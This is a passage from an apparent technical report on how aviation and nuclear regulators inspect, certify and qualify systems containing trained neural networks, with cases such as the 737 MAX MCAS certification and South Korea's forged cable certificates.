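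For an inspection of the software itself, Boeing's *First Article Inspection planning requirements* refers suppliers to a different standard, AS9115, which deals with software FAI under the control of production. SAE International's *AS9115A Quality Management Systems* (2017) supplements AS9100 for organisations that design, develop or produce deliverable software. It can also cover the support software that developers use to make and maintain the product. This could include the programs that train a neural network, although the published scope does not mention training data or machine learning. If the network runs on a programmable chip, the manufacturer and its customer must agree how far the standard applies.

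### A flight computer with a trained model inside

Suppose a supplier has built the first production flight computer for the altitude adviser. The computer holds a conventional program and a separate file with the frozen network's weights. The inspector can measure the case, check the certificates for the circuit boards and verify the connectors as on any other unit. For the model, there are four useful entries:

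| Entry | What it confirms | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Part numbers of the program and the weights file | The factory used the items that the design calls for | Whether the training data resemble the flights the aircraft will make |
| Version of the weights file | The computer does not hold an older model | Whether this version gives better advice than the last one |
| Checksum of the loaded file | The weights match the released file | Whether the released weights are right |
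| Result of a functional test | This computer gives the expected answers to the test cases | What it will answer in all other cases |

The part numbers go in the index on Form 1, and the version goes on Form 3. The test procedure and test report numbers go on Form 2. The checksum can go on Form 3 if the design data specify its value.

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from all the bits in a file. With a good 32-bit checksum, a randomly corrupted file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the expected number, so a match is strong evidence of a correct copy. However, if the developers trained the network on records with the altitudes in the wrong units, the faulty weights would still have a valid checksum.

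The functional test might feed 50 stored cases to the computer and compare its recommendations with those of the approved model. This could reveal a faulty memory chip or a processor that rounds numbers differently. If the network has 10 billion possible input combinations, as in the earlier example, the test covers one in every 200 million. Running more cases on each new computer would add little, since the copies of the model are identical.

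The same limits apply to conventional software. A factory inspector who checks a program's version number is not expected to find logical errors, and relies on the design approval for that version. From Level C upwards, a trained model lacks some of the usual evidence for that approval, so the version number recorded on the form has weaker support than it would for conventional software.

A customer's contract could apply AS9102 to the software and list the model's accuracy as a design characteristic. For instance, Form 3 might list a requirement that the recommendation be within 1,000 feet of the best level in 99% of 10,000 reference cases. An inspector could record the result, but the inspection would repeat a design test that the developers should already have passed. A good score would also give no information about the 100 cases that the requirement allows the model to get wrong.

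### Is training a special process?

In AS9102, a special process is one whose output inspectors cannot fully verify through later monitoring or measurement, so defects become apparent only in use. Welding is the usual example. An inspector can examine the surface of a joint and X-ray it, but can measure its strength directly only by breaking it.

Manufacturers therefore validate the welding process. They fix the current, speed, filler metal and shielding gas, make sample joints, and then cut, bend or pull them apart. If the samples are sound, qualified welders may use the same settings on real parts. Since Revision C, an outside firm that does such work must report the individual requirements and results in an FAI report or a detailed certificate, rather than just state that the work conforms.

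Training a neural network looks similar, because developers cannot fully verify the result by examining the weights or by testing, and some faults may appear only in service. This would seem to imply that an authority should approve the training process and trust the resulting network. The comparison is the author's analysis and does not come from the standards.

The comparison with manufacturing holds best for records and changes. A weld depends on the grade of metal and the machine settings, and a manufacturer has to document both because no one can determine them from the finished joint. A network depends on its data, training program and settings, which are just as hard to recover from the weights. If an engineer corrects a thousand mislabelled flights and retrains the model without recording it, no one will be able to tell from the finished file what changed. There was a similar gap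 at Renton, where the interior panels hid the bolt holes and nobody had a document instructing them to look behind the panels.

The triggers for repeating an FAI also apply well to AI. A factory must reconsider its FAI when a numerical-control program changes, even if the drawing does not. Similarly, developers should reconsider their evidence when they change the training program, a software library or the source of the data, even if the requirements for the model stay the same. A later section covers retraining after approval.

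Validation can prove less about a neural network than about a weld. Engineers can judge later welds from samples because the same metal and heat produce much the same joint, for reasons metallurgists understand. A joint that holds ten tonnes will also normally hold five. But two neural networks trained from different random parameters can have equal test scores and still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. A network that is right for a light aircraft and a heavy one may also be wrong for an aircraft of intermediate weight.

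Producing AI models also differs from producing welds. A factory may make thousands of slightly different welds, and it cannot break them all to find the weak ones. Developers train a model once, copy it exactly, and can test it for as long as they like without damaging it. Training therefore belongs mainly with the design evidence, even though it resembles a manufacturing process. An approved welding procedure lets a factory make the next joint without destructive testing, but developers would still have to test the next model even if their training procedure were approved.

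## Conformity inspection, delegated authority and the regulator's signature

The first article report is an agreement between a manufacturer and its customer. The authority carries out its own checks alongside it, and these produce a series of signatures, each covering something much narrower than the aircraft's overall safety.

### From application to airworthiness certificate

Suppose a US manufacturer is developing a new airliner that carries both the altitude adviser and the elevator controller. Under the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order that agency staff follow on such projects, the manufacturer applies with a certification plan that describes the design and how it intends to show compliance. The manufacturer and the FAA then settle the certification basis, which is the list of rules the aircraft must meet. If the existing rules do not cover a novel feature, the FAA can add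 a special condition, normally after public comment. The condition must not raise or lower the level of safety. If the design does not literally comply with a rule but compensates in another way, the FAA can find that it is equally safe.

The plan then gives the means of compliance for each rule, such as a ground test, a flight test or an analysis. It needs to explain a trained model in much more detail than a common method like DO-178C. A later section covers the issue papers in which the FAA has been settling how to treat trained models.

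Test results mean little if the item tested differs from the design on file. The applicant must therefore inspect every test article completely and sign a statement that it conforms. FAA engineers choose the features that could affect the result and ask one of the agency's manufacturing inspectors to check them. The inspector checks a newcomer's work more closely than that of a company with a proven quality system. For the latter, sampling may be enough.

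The manufacturer first flies the aircraft under an experimental certificate and reports the results. If they look acceptable, the FAA issues a type inspection authorisation, and its pilots repeat a selection of the tests. Meanwhile, the agency's operations specialists decide what training pilots will need. At a final meeting, the FAA confirms that no issues remain open and issues the type certificate. The manufacturer may apply for a production certificate at any point but cannot receive it before the type certificate is issued. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft* (2026) applies to the agency's inspectors and to certain people designated to represent it.

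| Document | Who signs | What the signature attests |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of conformity | The applicant or its authorised agent | This article matches the design data |
| Statement of compliance | The applicant | The applicant has met the applicable requirements |
| Type inspection authorisation | The FAA | The data are good enough for official inspections and flight tests to begin |
| Type certificate | The FAA | The design complies and has no known unsafe feature |
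| Production certificate | The FAA | The company's organisation and quality system meet the rules for building the approved design |
| Airworthiness certificate | An FAA inspector or an authorised designee | This aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation |

The FAA may choose not to review some of the applicant's data before it signs a type certificate, although it keeps the right to review that data at any time.

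### Checking the software in the unit

For software, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), Order 8110.49A, splits conformity inspection into two stages. The first covers the software as a part and comes before any official test. An FAA engineer or authorised designee confirms that the version to be tested complies with its design data and plans, that its files are under configuration control, and that any tools requiring qualification are qualified. If tool qualification is unfinished, a record of the tools' configuration is enough at this stage.

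The engineer then asks an inspector to verify four things:

- The right build and load files came out of the controlled library.
- The staff followed the approved instructions for building and loading them.
- The integrity checks and part numbers are correct in the unit itself.
- The test equipment matches the approved test plan.

The second stage takes place before official ground or flight tests of the whole aircraft. The inspector confirms that the correct software version is in the correct hardware and that it starts up properly. The loading procedure should produce an error if the part numbers do not match. The inspector can watch the loading or rely on the manufacturer's records of it. Watching looks considerably safer, given the missing record at Renton.

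In August 2019, the FAA's *Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware Criteria for Supporting Conformity Inspections* (2019) superseded this chapter's content on conformity. The agency now lists that notice as inactive, and the 2023 revision of the type certification order still refers inspectors to the 2018 chapter. That revision mainly updated office names, so the reference may be left over from an earlier version. The chapter's steps are a good guide to what a software conformity inspection involves, but an applicant should ask the FAA which text governs its project.

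An inspector could carry out nearly all of these steps on the altitude adviser without knowing any machine learning. The type certification order also has inspectors check whether records show that the object code came from released source code by approved procedures. This is difficult for a weights file because the equivalent record would have to cover the training run and the later conversion. The 2018 order's minimum list of what makes up a software type design includes requirements, source code and executable code, but not training data.

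### How closely the FAA looks

The same order offers worksheets for deciding how involved the FAA should be in a software project. Engineers score the applicant's experience, ability and record, the software itself, and the designees, and higher scores indicate less FAA involvement. Novelty counts for at most 10 of the 212 points available. A company with full marks elsewhere could score zero for everything about the current system, including its complexity, novelty and unusual methods, and still have 170 points. A score above 130 leads to the lowest involvement available for the software's level, which is medium for Levels A and B and low for Level C. Level D software gets low involvement whatever its score.

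The worksheets are optional examples. They are based on the idea that a company's good record with earlier software predicts good work on its next product. That is reasonable when the next product uses the same methods, but much less so when it is the company's first neural network.

### Auditing the factory

Once production starts, the FAA audits the companies that hold production approvals. The FAA's *Certificate Management of Production Approval Holders* (2026), Order 8120.23B, signed on 20 May 2026, requires a risk assessment of each active company every year between January and March. It first places the company in one of three levels according to how much harm its faulty products could do across the aviation system. A Level 1 company typically builds more than 100 aircraft a year, has at least two models in production, and buys critical parts or major assemblies from 20 or more suppliers.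 A second assessment rates how likely the organisation is to produce items that do not conform. Together, the two ratings fix the minimum number of audits:

| Level | Organisational risk | Audits at places of manufacture | Longest gap between quality system audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 18 a year | 24 months |
| 1 | Medium | 12 a year | 24 months |
| 1 | Low | 6 a year | 36 months |
| 2 | High | 4 a year | 24 months |
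| 2 | Medium | 2 a year | 36 months |
| 2 | Low | 1 a year | 48 months |
| 3 | Medium | 1 every 2 years | None set |
| 3 | Low | 1 every 3 years | None set |

The FAA then decides which sites to visit. If a company does 80% of the production itself, about 80% of the audits should take place at its own plants and the rest at suppliers. Recent quality escapes, relocation and new manufacturing methods give a site higher priority. The principal inspector, the FAA official responsible for the company, audits the company's own facilities, while supplier control audits cover its suppliers. Quality system audits, often done by a team, cover the whole quality system. Every audit includes a check of actual products.

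The 2026 edition adds an assessment of risk within each facility, which inspectors must repeat every quarter at the highest-risk companies. It also instructs them to review earlier findings together and decide whether a fault is isolated or systemic. This should catch a pattern like Boeing's repeated compliance problems with its removal procedure. For a frozen model, the audits can show that a factory keeps loading the approved file, but they can examine little of the training, which takes place before production.

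### Why company employees sign for the FAA

The FAA has far too few engineers to make every finding of compliance itself. Heavy workloads limit their involvement to "a small fraction of the whole", according to the type certification order. US law therefore lets the agency authorise outsiders to act for it. Some are individuals, such as the designated engineering representatives who approve technical data. Others work in a unit inside a manufacturer that holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The manufacturer pays them, but they make findings on the FAA's behalf.

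At the start of a project, FAA staff decide which findings to keep rather than delegate. They always keep special conditions, findings of equivalent safety and unusual compliance questions, and treat the rest as suitable for delegation. They may review some delegated findings and accept others without review, but under the order they must not tell the company which ones they review.

One argument for delegation is efficiency. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from the aviation trade association NATA, quotes the FAA's view that it can manage organisations more efficiently than many individual designees. Another argument is expertise, because the engineers who know most about a new system usually work for the company that designed it. Delegation also frees the agency's own specialists to work on the hardest questions, provided they can identify those questions.

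### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres its nose rose too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. False readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS contained no machine learning. A conformity inspection would not have prevented the crashes, because the fault was in the approved design.

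The Transportation Department's Inspector General (2020) found that the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the maximum tail movement per activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not.

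Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the change. As a result, the manuals and training material did not mention MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in its certification documents. Separate groups in the FAA received fragments of information about it, so nobody there could easily assess the function as a whole.

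The hazard assessment failed because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the tail movement caused by unintended MCAS activation. According to the NTSB's 2019 safety recommendations, Boeing relied on this assumption to classify such activation in normal flight as major. The ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply to that class, so the design could depend on one sensor. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by making the tail move, but did not simulate a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the false sensor readings also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, which the crews had to deal with at the same time.

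The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes an earlier warning from a 2012 simulator session, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

### What changed afterwards

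The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires applicants for airliner type certificates to disclose safety-critical information. This includes the operation and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA implemented part of this requirement through interim policy, including *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2025). The requirement would cover an elevator controller that could act without the pilot, but probably not an altitude adviser that only makes recommendations.

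The law also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, which directly addresses the error in the MCAS assessment. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), in force since October 2025, implements other provisions. Under the draft, the FAA would approve the unit members whom type-certificate holders select and assign them advisers from the agency. A separate team supports investigations when a company is accused of interfering with its unit members, according to the FAA's *ODA Webinar Presentation*.

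These measures reduce the conflict of interest but cannot remove it, because the company still employs the people who judge its work. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly over pay and furloughs. In September 2025, the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

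Delegation alone does not explain the failures in certifying the 737 MAX. The Inspector General's second report, in 2021, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. An FAA engineer given the same incomplete documents might have signed them too. The stronger argument against delegation is that it took FAA engineers away from the detailed work in which they might have noticed what was missing.

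### Signing for a trained model

Signatories need different information depending on what they are signing for. The inspector who checks the altitude adviser's flight computer needs the correct part numbers and checksum and a record of the loading. The engineer who approves the design must judge evidence, for which the type certification order sets a useful standard. The FAA keeps no list of approved analysis methods, because even a well-established method can produce a wrong answer. The applicant must show that the data are valid, and the engineer must find that the analysis does not violate the assumptions of the problem.

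The main assumption in testing a trained model is that the test cases resemble the flights the aircraft will make. The engineer can conclude little from a high accuracy score for the adviser without knowing where the cases came from. If every flight in the test set was in a temperate climate, the score gives no direct evidence about performance on a hot day in Dubai. The engineer would also need to know whether any test data had leaked into training, what the failures had in common, and whether the tests used the converted model that the aircraft will carry.

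Whoever signs for the whole system needs to know what the safety assessment assumes about the crew. The adviser's Level D rating depends on pilots noticing a poor recommendation. Given the MCAS accidents, the signatory should ask for trials in which pilots receive plausible but wrong advice during a busy flight. If a later change let the adviser pass its recommendations to the autopilot, everyone who relied on the original assumption would need to know.

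Machine learning strengthens the case both for and against delegation. The company's engineers know the data far better than any outsider. But outsiders cannot read a design in the weights, so they depend even more on what those engineers choose to disclose. FAA policy excludes from full delegation "new standards that are developing an experience base". Standards for trained models fit that description, so the agency should make these findings itself for now, and it will need engineers who can question a data set.

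## Qualifying digital safety systems and AI in nuclear plants

The reactor protection system is the nuclear counterpart of the elevator controller. It compares measurements such as coolant pressure and neutron flux with fixed limits. When the measurements go out of range, it trips the reactor, dropping the control rods in to stop the chain reaction. An elevator controller works throughout every flight, but a protection system may go years without a real demand, so engineers usually state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. If a plant needs a trip once a year and the system fails once in 10,000 demands, the reactor should fail to trip about once in 10,000 years.

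In the United States, the company that operates a plant holds a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company may buy equipment from dozens of suppliers, but it remains responsible for all of that equipment.

### From safety class to licence

Designers first decide which equipment is safety-related. Under the NRC's rules for today's large reactors, equipment is safety-related if it must keep working during and after a design-basis accident to hold the coolant in, shut the reactor down safely or limit the release of radioactive material. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards are common outside the US, grades safety functions from Category A down to Category C.

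The required quality depends on the class. Criterion 1 of the NRC's general design criteria, as reproduced by What is Nuclear, requires quality standards "commensurate with the importance of the safety functions". If a recognised code is not sufficient for the function, the applicant must supplement it. An applicant therefore could not defend a trained model just by showing that its developers had followed a standard for hand-written programs.

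Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets 18 criteria for the quality programme for safety-related equipment. The appendix dates from 1970, according to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Someone other than the designer must verify the design, and the buyer must check purchased items. Other criteria cover special processes, tests, measuring instruments, nonconforming items, corrective action, records and audits. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard NQA-1 turns the criteria into working requirements and includes a part on software.

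US designers of digital safety systems use two standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE 603 sets criteria for any safety system, such as independence between channels and the ability to survive a single failure. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for programmable devices. Elsewhere, IEC 60880 covers software for Category A functions. Like DO-178C, these standards call for a planned development process, independent verification and strict version control. Under these standards, a trained model raises the same traceability problem as in aviation. IEC 60880 also favours simple, predictable programs. A frozen network has an advantage here because it performs the same number of operations every time.

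The supplier then has to show that the hardware survives the conditions in which the plant will need it. Equipment inside the reactor building may have to work in steam, heat and radiation after a pipe breaks. Test engineers age a sample artificially and expose it to those conditions. For earthquakes, they bolt it to a shaking table and typically simulate five moderate earthquakes followed by the largest one the plant must withstand.

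These tests would cover the computer that runs a trained model but not the effect of heat and radiation on the model's inputs. Either can make a sensor drift or add noise to its signal, so the model may receive data unlike any it was trained on just when the plant needs it. Engineers could record the sensors' output during qualification and use the recordings to test the model.

In a factory acceptance test, the supplier assembles the complete system, feeds it simulated signals and checks that it trips at the right values and within the required time. After delivery, the plant's staff repeat many of the checks in a site acceptance test, which can reveal transport damage or wiring mistakes. Further tests follow after installers connect the real sensors and breakers and before the system enters operation.

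Nobody can stage a real accident for these tests. That matters less for a conventional trip function, where a reviewer can see that the program compares pressure with a limit. A model trained to recognise accidents would learn mostly from computer simulations, because real accidents are rare. If a simulation were wrong about how a pipe break develops, the model could learn the mistake and still pass a factory test that used the same simulation.

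NRC staff review the design and the development plans and may audit the supplier. At an operating plant, a new protection system normally needs a licence amendment, although 10 CFR 50.59 (covered in a later section) lets operators make lesser changes without one. The staff used to wait for the factory test results before approving a digital system. Since 2018, they can also approve the design earlier and rely on the operator's plan for overseeing the supplier. This gives the operator more certainty before it pays for the equipment, but early approval would be harder to justify for a trained model because so much of the evidence comes from testing the finished product.

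### When all four channels are wrong together

Protection systems commonly have four channels and trip the reactor if any two of them call for it. Such a system fails only if at least three channels fail. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of being out of order when an accident happens:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

Now suppose that all four channels run the same program, and that the accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an error in it. This common-cause failure is 25 times as likely as the random failures together, and a fifth identical channel would not make it less likely.

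Since 1993, the NRC has had a policy on errors that could disable every channel of a digital safety system. Analysts divide the system into blocks that could share an error, such as all the processors with the same software, and assume that one kind of block fails in every channel at once. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, they calculate what would happen under realistic assumptions. If too much radiation would be released, the plant needs another means of protection that is unlikely to share the error. This can be a system built on different technology, or action by the operators if they have enough time. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that do not depend on the failed software. In 2023, the commissioners began to allow other ways to address the risk if an applicant can justify them with a risk assessment.

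Defence-in-depth and diversity analysis suits AI quite well because it assumes the software has failed and does not require anyone to know why. An applicant could treat a trained model as one more block in the analysis. However, the diverse backup may then have to be good enough to protect the plant alone, which may leave the operator with little reason to use the model. Two networks trained on the same simulated accidents would be poor backups for each other.

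The NRC has proposed adding the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, the standard behind these systems, to its regulations, which already include the 1991 edition. The newer edition has guidance on common-cause failure. The NRC published the proposal in December 2025 as *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025). NRC staff briefed the agency's advisory committee on the change and prepared draft wording for it. Under that wording, applications filed between May 1999 and shortly after the new rule's publication could meet either edition, and only part of the 2018 clause on common-cause failure would be compulsory for them. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), from the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, is dated 1 September and gives 30 October 2026 as the expected date of the final rule.

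### Commercial-grade dedication

Many good components come from factories without an Appendix B programme, because the nuclear market is too small to justify the cost of one. Commercial-grade dedication lets a buyer, or a firm acting for it, accept such an item for safety-related use. Engineers work out what the item must do in an accident and how it could fail. From this they derive its critical characteristics, the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function.

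The buyer can verify an item's critical characteristics by testing and inspecting it on arrival, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the work at the supplier's factory, or examining the item's record in service. For digital devices, US practice divides these characteristics into physical properties, performance and dependability. Dependability covers things a receiving inspector cannot measure, such as how carefully the developers worked and how they handle reported faults. Since 2022, the NRC has accepted independent certification to a safety integrity level as part of the evidence for dependability.

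None of this guidance says what the critical characteristics of a trained model are, but the method can be applied to an example. Suppose an operator wants to use a commercial pressure transmitter that contains a small frozen network, which corrects the reading for temperature:

| Kind of characteristic | For an ordinary transmitter | Added for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Part number, dimensions, connectors | Checksum of the weights, version of the program, type of processor |
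| Performance | Accuracy and response time | Largest error anywhere in the operational design domain, response to inputs outside it |
| Dependability | Development process, fault reports, control of changes | Origin of the training data, separation of training and test data, record of the training run, notice of any retraining |

The buyer can verify the first two rows by testing. The network has two inputs, so 1,000 steps of pressure and 1,000 of temperature give a million combinations, which a test rig running 1,000 cases a second would finish in about 17 minutes. Verifying the third row requires visiting the supplier and examining its data, which the supplier may regard as a trade secret. Service history helps less than it does for a valve, because how one set of weights performed is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

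The dense tests might compensate for gaps in the supplier's records for this transmitter, but they could not for a camera system with thousands of inputs or a large language model that the supplier updates every few months. If a buyer cannot list the properties that make an item safe, the buyer has nothing to verify and should stop the dedication.

### The forged cable certificates

In May 2013, South Korea's nuclear regulator announced that four reactors, Shin-Kori 1 and 2 and Shin-Wolsong 1 and 2, contained control cables with forged test certificates. The cables carry signals to safety equipment during an accident. Samples had failed a test that simulated a loss of coolant, and somebody had altered the results to show that they had passed. The regulator shut down the two reactors that were running and kept the other two off until workers had replaced the cables. The first reactors restarted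 in January 2014.

An anonymous tip, rather than an inspection, led to the discovery. Prosecutors charged people at the cable maker, the testing firm and the engineering company that had approved the forged reports. The reports looked complete, so a reviewer who checked only that each cable had a signed certificate would have found nothing wrong. To find the forgery, someone independent had to obtain the laboratory's original data or repeat the test.

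A supplier could forge an accuracy score for a trained model just as easily, but a buyer could check it much more cheaply. Repeating an accident test on a cable requires a laboratory and destroys the sample, whereas a buyer can retest a model with a computer and a set of cases the supplier has never seen. Training records are harder to check, because the weights do not show which data the developers used.

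The NRC is now considering less supervision of suppliers. In July 2026, it proposed a rule that includes Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes Appendix T as performance-based, closer to the quality terms of other industries, and free of NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". Only plants that repeat an earlier design and use the same safety equipment as the first plant could use it. A retrained AI model would probably count as a change to that equipment.

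The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the proposal and would consider extending it to first plants. It also found a gap in the new software requirement, which covers only safety functions under design-basis conditions and would miss digital systems that are not safety-related but still matter to the plant's overall risk. Operators are likely to try AI in those systems before they try it in a protection system. The final rule is due on 26 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline.

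### The British safety case

The NRC mostly checks whether an applicant has met its rules and the standards it endorses. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets broader goals and leaves the operator to argue, in a written safety case, that the plant meets them and that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. ONR publishes the principles its inspectors use to judge the argument, but an operator may depart from them if it can defend an alternative.

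For important software, the argument has two legs. The first, production excellence, requires evidence that the developers followed good modern standards, ran a sound quality system and tested thoroughly. The operator has to compensate for any weaknesses. The second leg is independent confidence-building, in which people separate from the supplier examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. At Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995, independent analysts used mathematical tools to examine the source code of the computerised protection system. They also compared the machine code in its memory chips with the source code. The plant has a second protection system that uses magnetic logic and no software.

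The second leg is a useful idea for trained models. An independent team could gather its own test data, look for patterns in the failures, and compare the converted model in the plant's computer with the one the developers trained. But the team would still lack the kind of evidence that analysts could get from the source code at Sizewell B. The first leg is also weak because it depends on accepted standards. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, says there are few consensus standards for AI.

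In Britain, ONR also expects a safety case to state the probability that a protection system will fail on demand, and its assessors are reluctant to accept a figure lower than about one in 10,000 for a computer-based system. Statistical tests can support such a claim, as a later section explains. But in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC state that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. An operator would therefore have to base its claim on the equipment around the model.

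The two approaches have much in common in practice. An international task force of regulators maintains a common position on safety-critical software. The NRC is not a member, but it commented on drafts and republished the 2022 revision with two appendices of its own.

### What the regulators advise on AI

The paper by the three regulators is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and acceptance of an AI system by one of them would not bind the others. It sorts uses of AI by the effect of a failure and by how far the AI acts without people:

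| Region | Effect of failure on safety or security | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal or none | Informs people's decisions | Searching old maintenance reports |
| 2 | Minimal or none | Acts with little or no human intervention | Sorting routine work requests |
| 3 | Could be significant | Produces output that people can check before using it | Helping to design or maintain a safety system |
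| 4 | Could be significant | Acts before people can reasonably check | AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

The regulators provide the examples for regions 3 and 4. In the most instructive one, an AI system analyses maintenance data from the turbine, which is not part of the reactor, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can force a reactor trip, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. Classifying the AI by the equipment it analyses would miss this effect, so the operator has to trace the consequences through the whole plant.

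CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, and they accept that this will sometimes rule out AI. If a plant does use AI, conventional components could restrict its output to a safe range. The regulators doubt that testing alone could give significant assurance for most AI systems. They are also concerned that reactor operators, who can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions, cannot do the same with a neural network. Some operators may distrust the AI, while others may come to rely on it so much that they no longer provide an effective check.

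The regulators are more favourable where AI reduces a known danger. If a robot takes over work with radioactive material in a sealed glove box, the lower radiation dose to workers may far outweigh a negligible risk that the robot damages the box. ONR had already explored such uses in a trial with the Environment Agency, reported in 2023. Regulators and industry specialists discussed proposals to use AI in robotics and in checking the structural integrity of plant components, but did not approve either for use.

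### Are the existing rules enough?

In October 2024, the NRC published a review by the Southwest Research Institute of whether NRC rules could accommodate AI. The institute reviewed more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations, and found possible gaps in 71. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the largest group concerned periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides are written for work done by people. Other gaps concerned AI calculations, tests before start-up, software for safety-related uses, and operator training.

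Few regulations would prohibit AI. Most require that something be done without specifying that a person must do it, and most leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions include emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), for which the regulations call for models based on physics. An applicant could not simply replace these models with a neural network trained on past results.

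On a web page updated in November 2026, the NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" and says more guidance may help in some areas. This summarizes the review fairly, but the review compared AI with the wording of the rules without applying them to an actual AI system. A rule that requires adequate testing can cover AI without specifying how much testing of a neural network is adequate.

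In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), the NRC's own working group similarly reported that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete. The institute had recommended guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design and documenting predictions. The group preferred to write guidance for particular uses first. Its least favoured options included writing new regulations, relying on consensus standards and changing nothing. It also pointed to earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning, which give the agency some experience to build on. One, from 2000, concerned software that estimates what each sensor should read and reports those that have drifted.

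An international project called RegLab tried out the argument for one use in more detail. It is run by the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and brings regulators, operators and developers together to work through a hypothetical proposal. Its first case was an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025 to discuss it using a mock safety case, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*. The participating organisations included ONR and the NRC.

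The group saw potential for earlier warnings and lower costs. According to *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, it concluded that an explanation of the AI's output is necessary but not sufficient where safety consequences are high. This matters because developers often offer explainability as the remedy for black-box models. A plausible explanation may help an engineer find a mistake, but it does not protect the reactor if nobody finds the mistake in time.

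The need for other protection was clearest when participants considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They also wanted independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions of its training. The exercise shows what experienced regulators would ask for, but it did not measure how well any system performs. The report recommends further work on how to verify AI and set its boundaries.

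### Part 53

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, the newest American licensing route for reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It applies to any reactor technology and replaces many fixed requirements with risk analysis, but applicants remain subject to the quality rules in Appendix B. *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* had argued against separate quality rules because they would be almost identical to Appendix B and would burden suppliers that already had a programme.

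The main section on design, eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements* (2026), requires designers to assign each safety function to a suitable combination of human action, automation, active or passive equipment, and the reactor's inherent characteristics, but it does not mention software or AI. Designers must also show by analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these that safety features will work in the full range of conditions. For safety-related features, they must use consensus standards that the NRC has accepted, wherever such standards apply.

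Part 53 may be harder for AI than the older rules in one respect, even though nothing in the section rules AI out. Probabilistic risk assessment is central to safety classification under the new rule, whereas under the older rules it mostly complements other methods, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A risk assessment needs a failure probability for each important component, and the three regulators know of no way to produce one for AI. An analysis showing that the plant is safe even if the AI always fails would probably be acceptable, but it would again give the AI no credit for safety.

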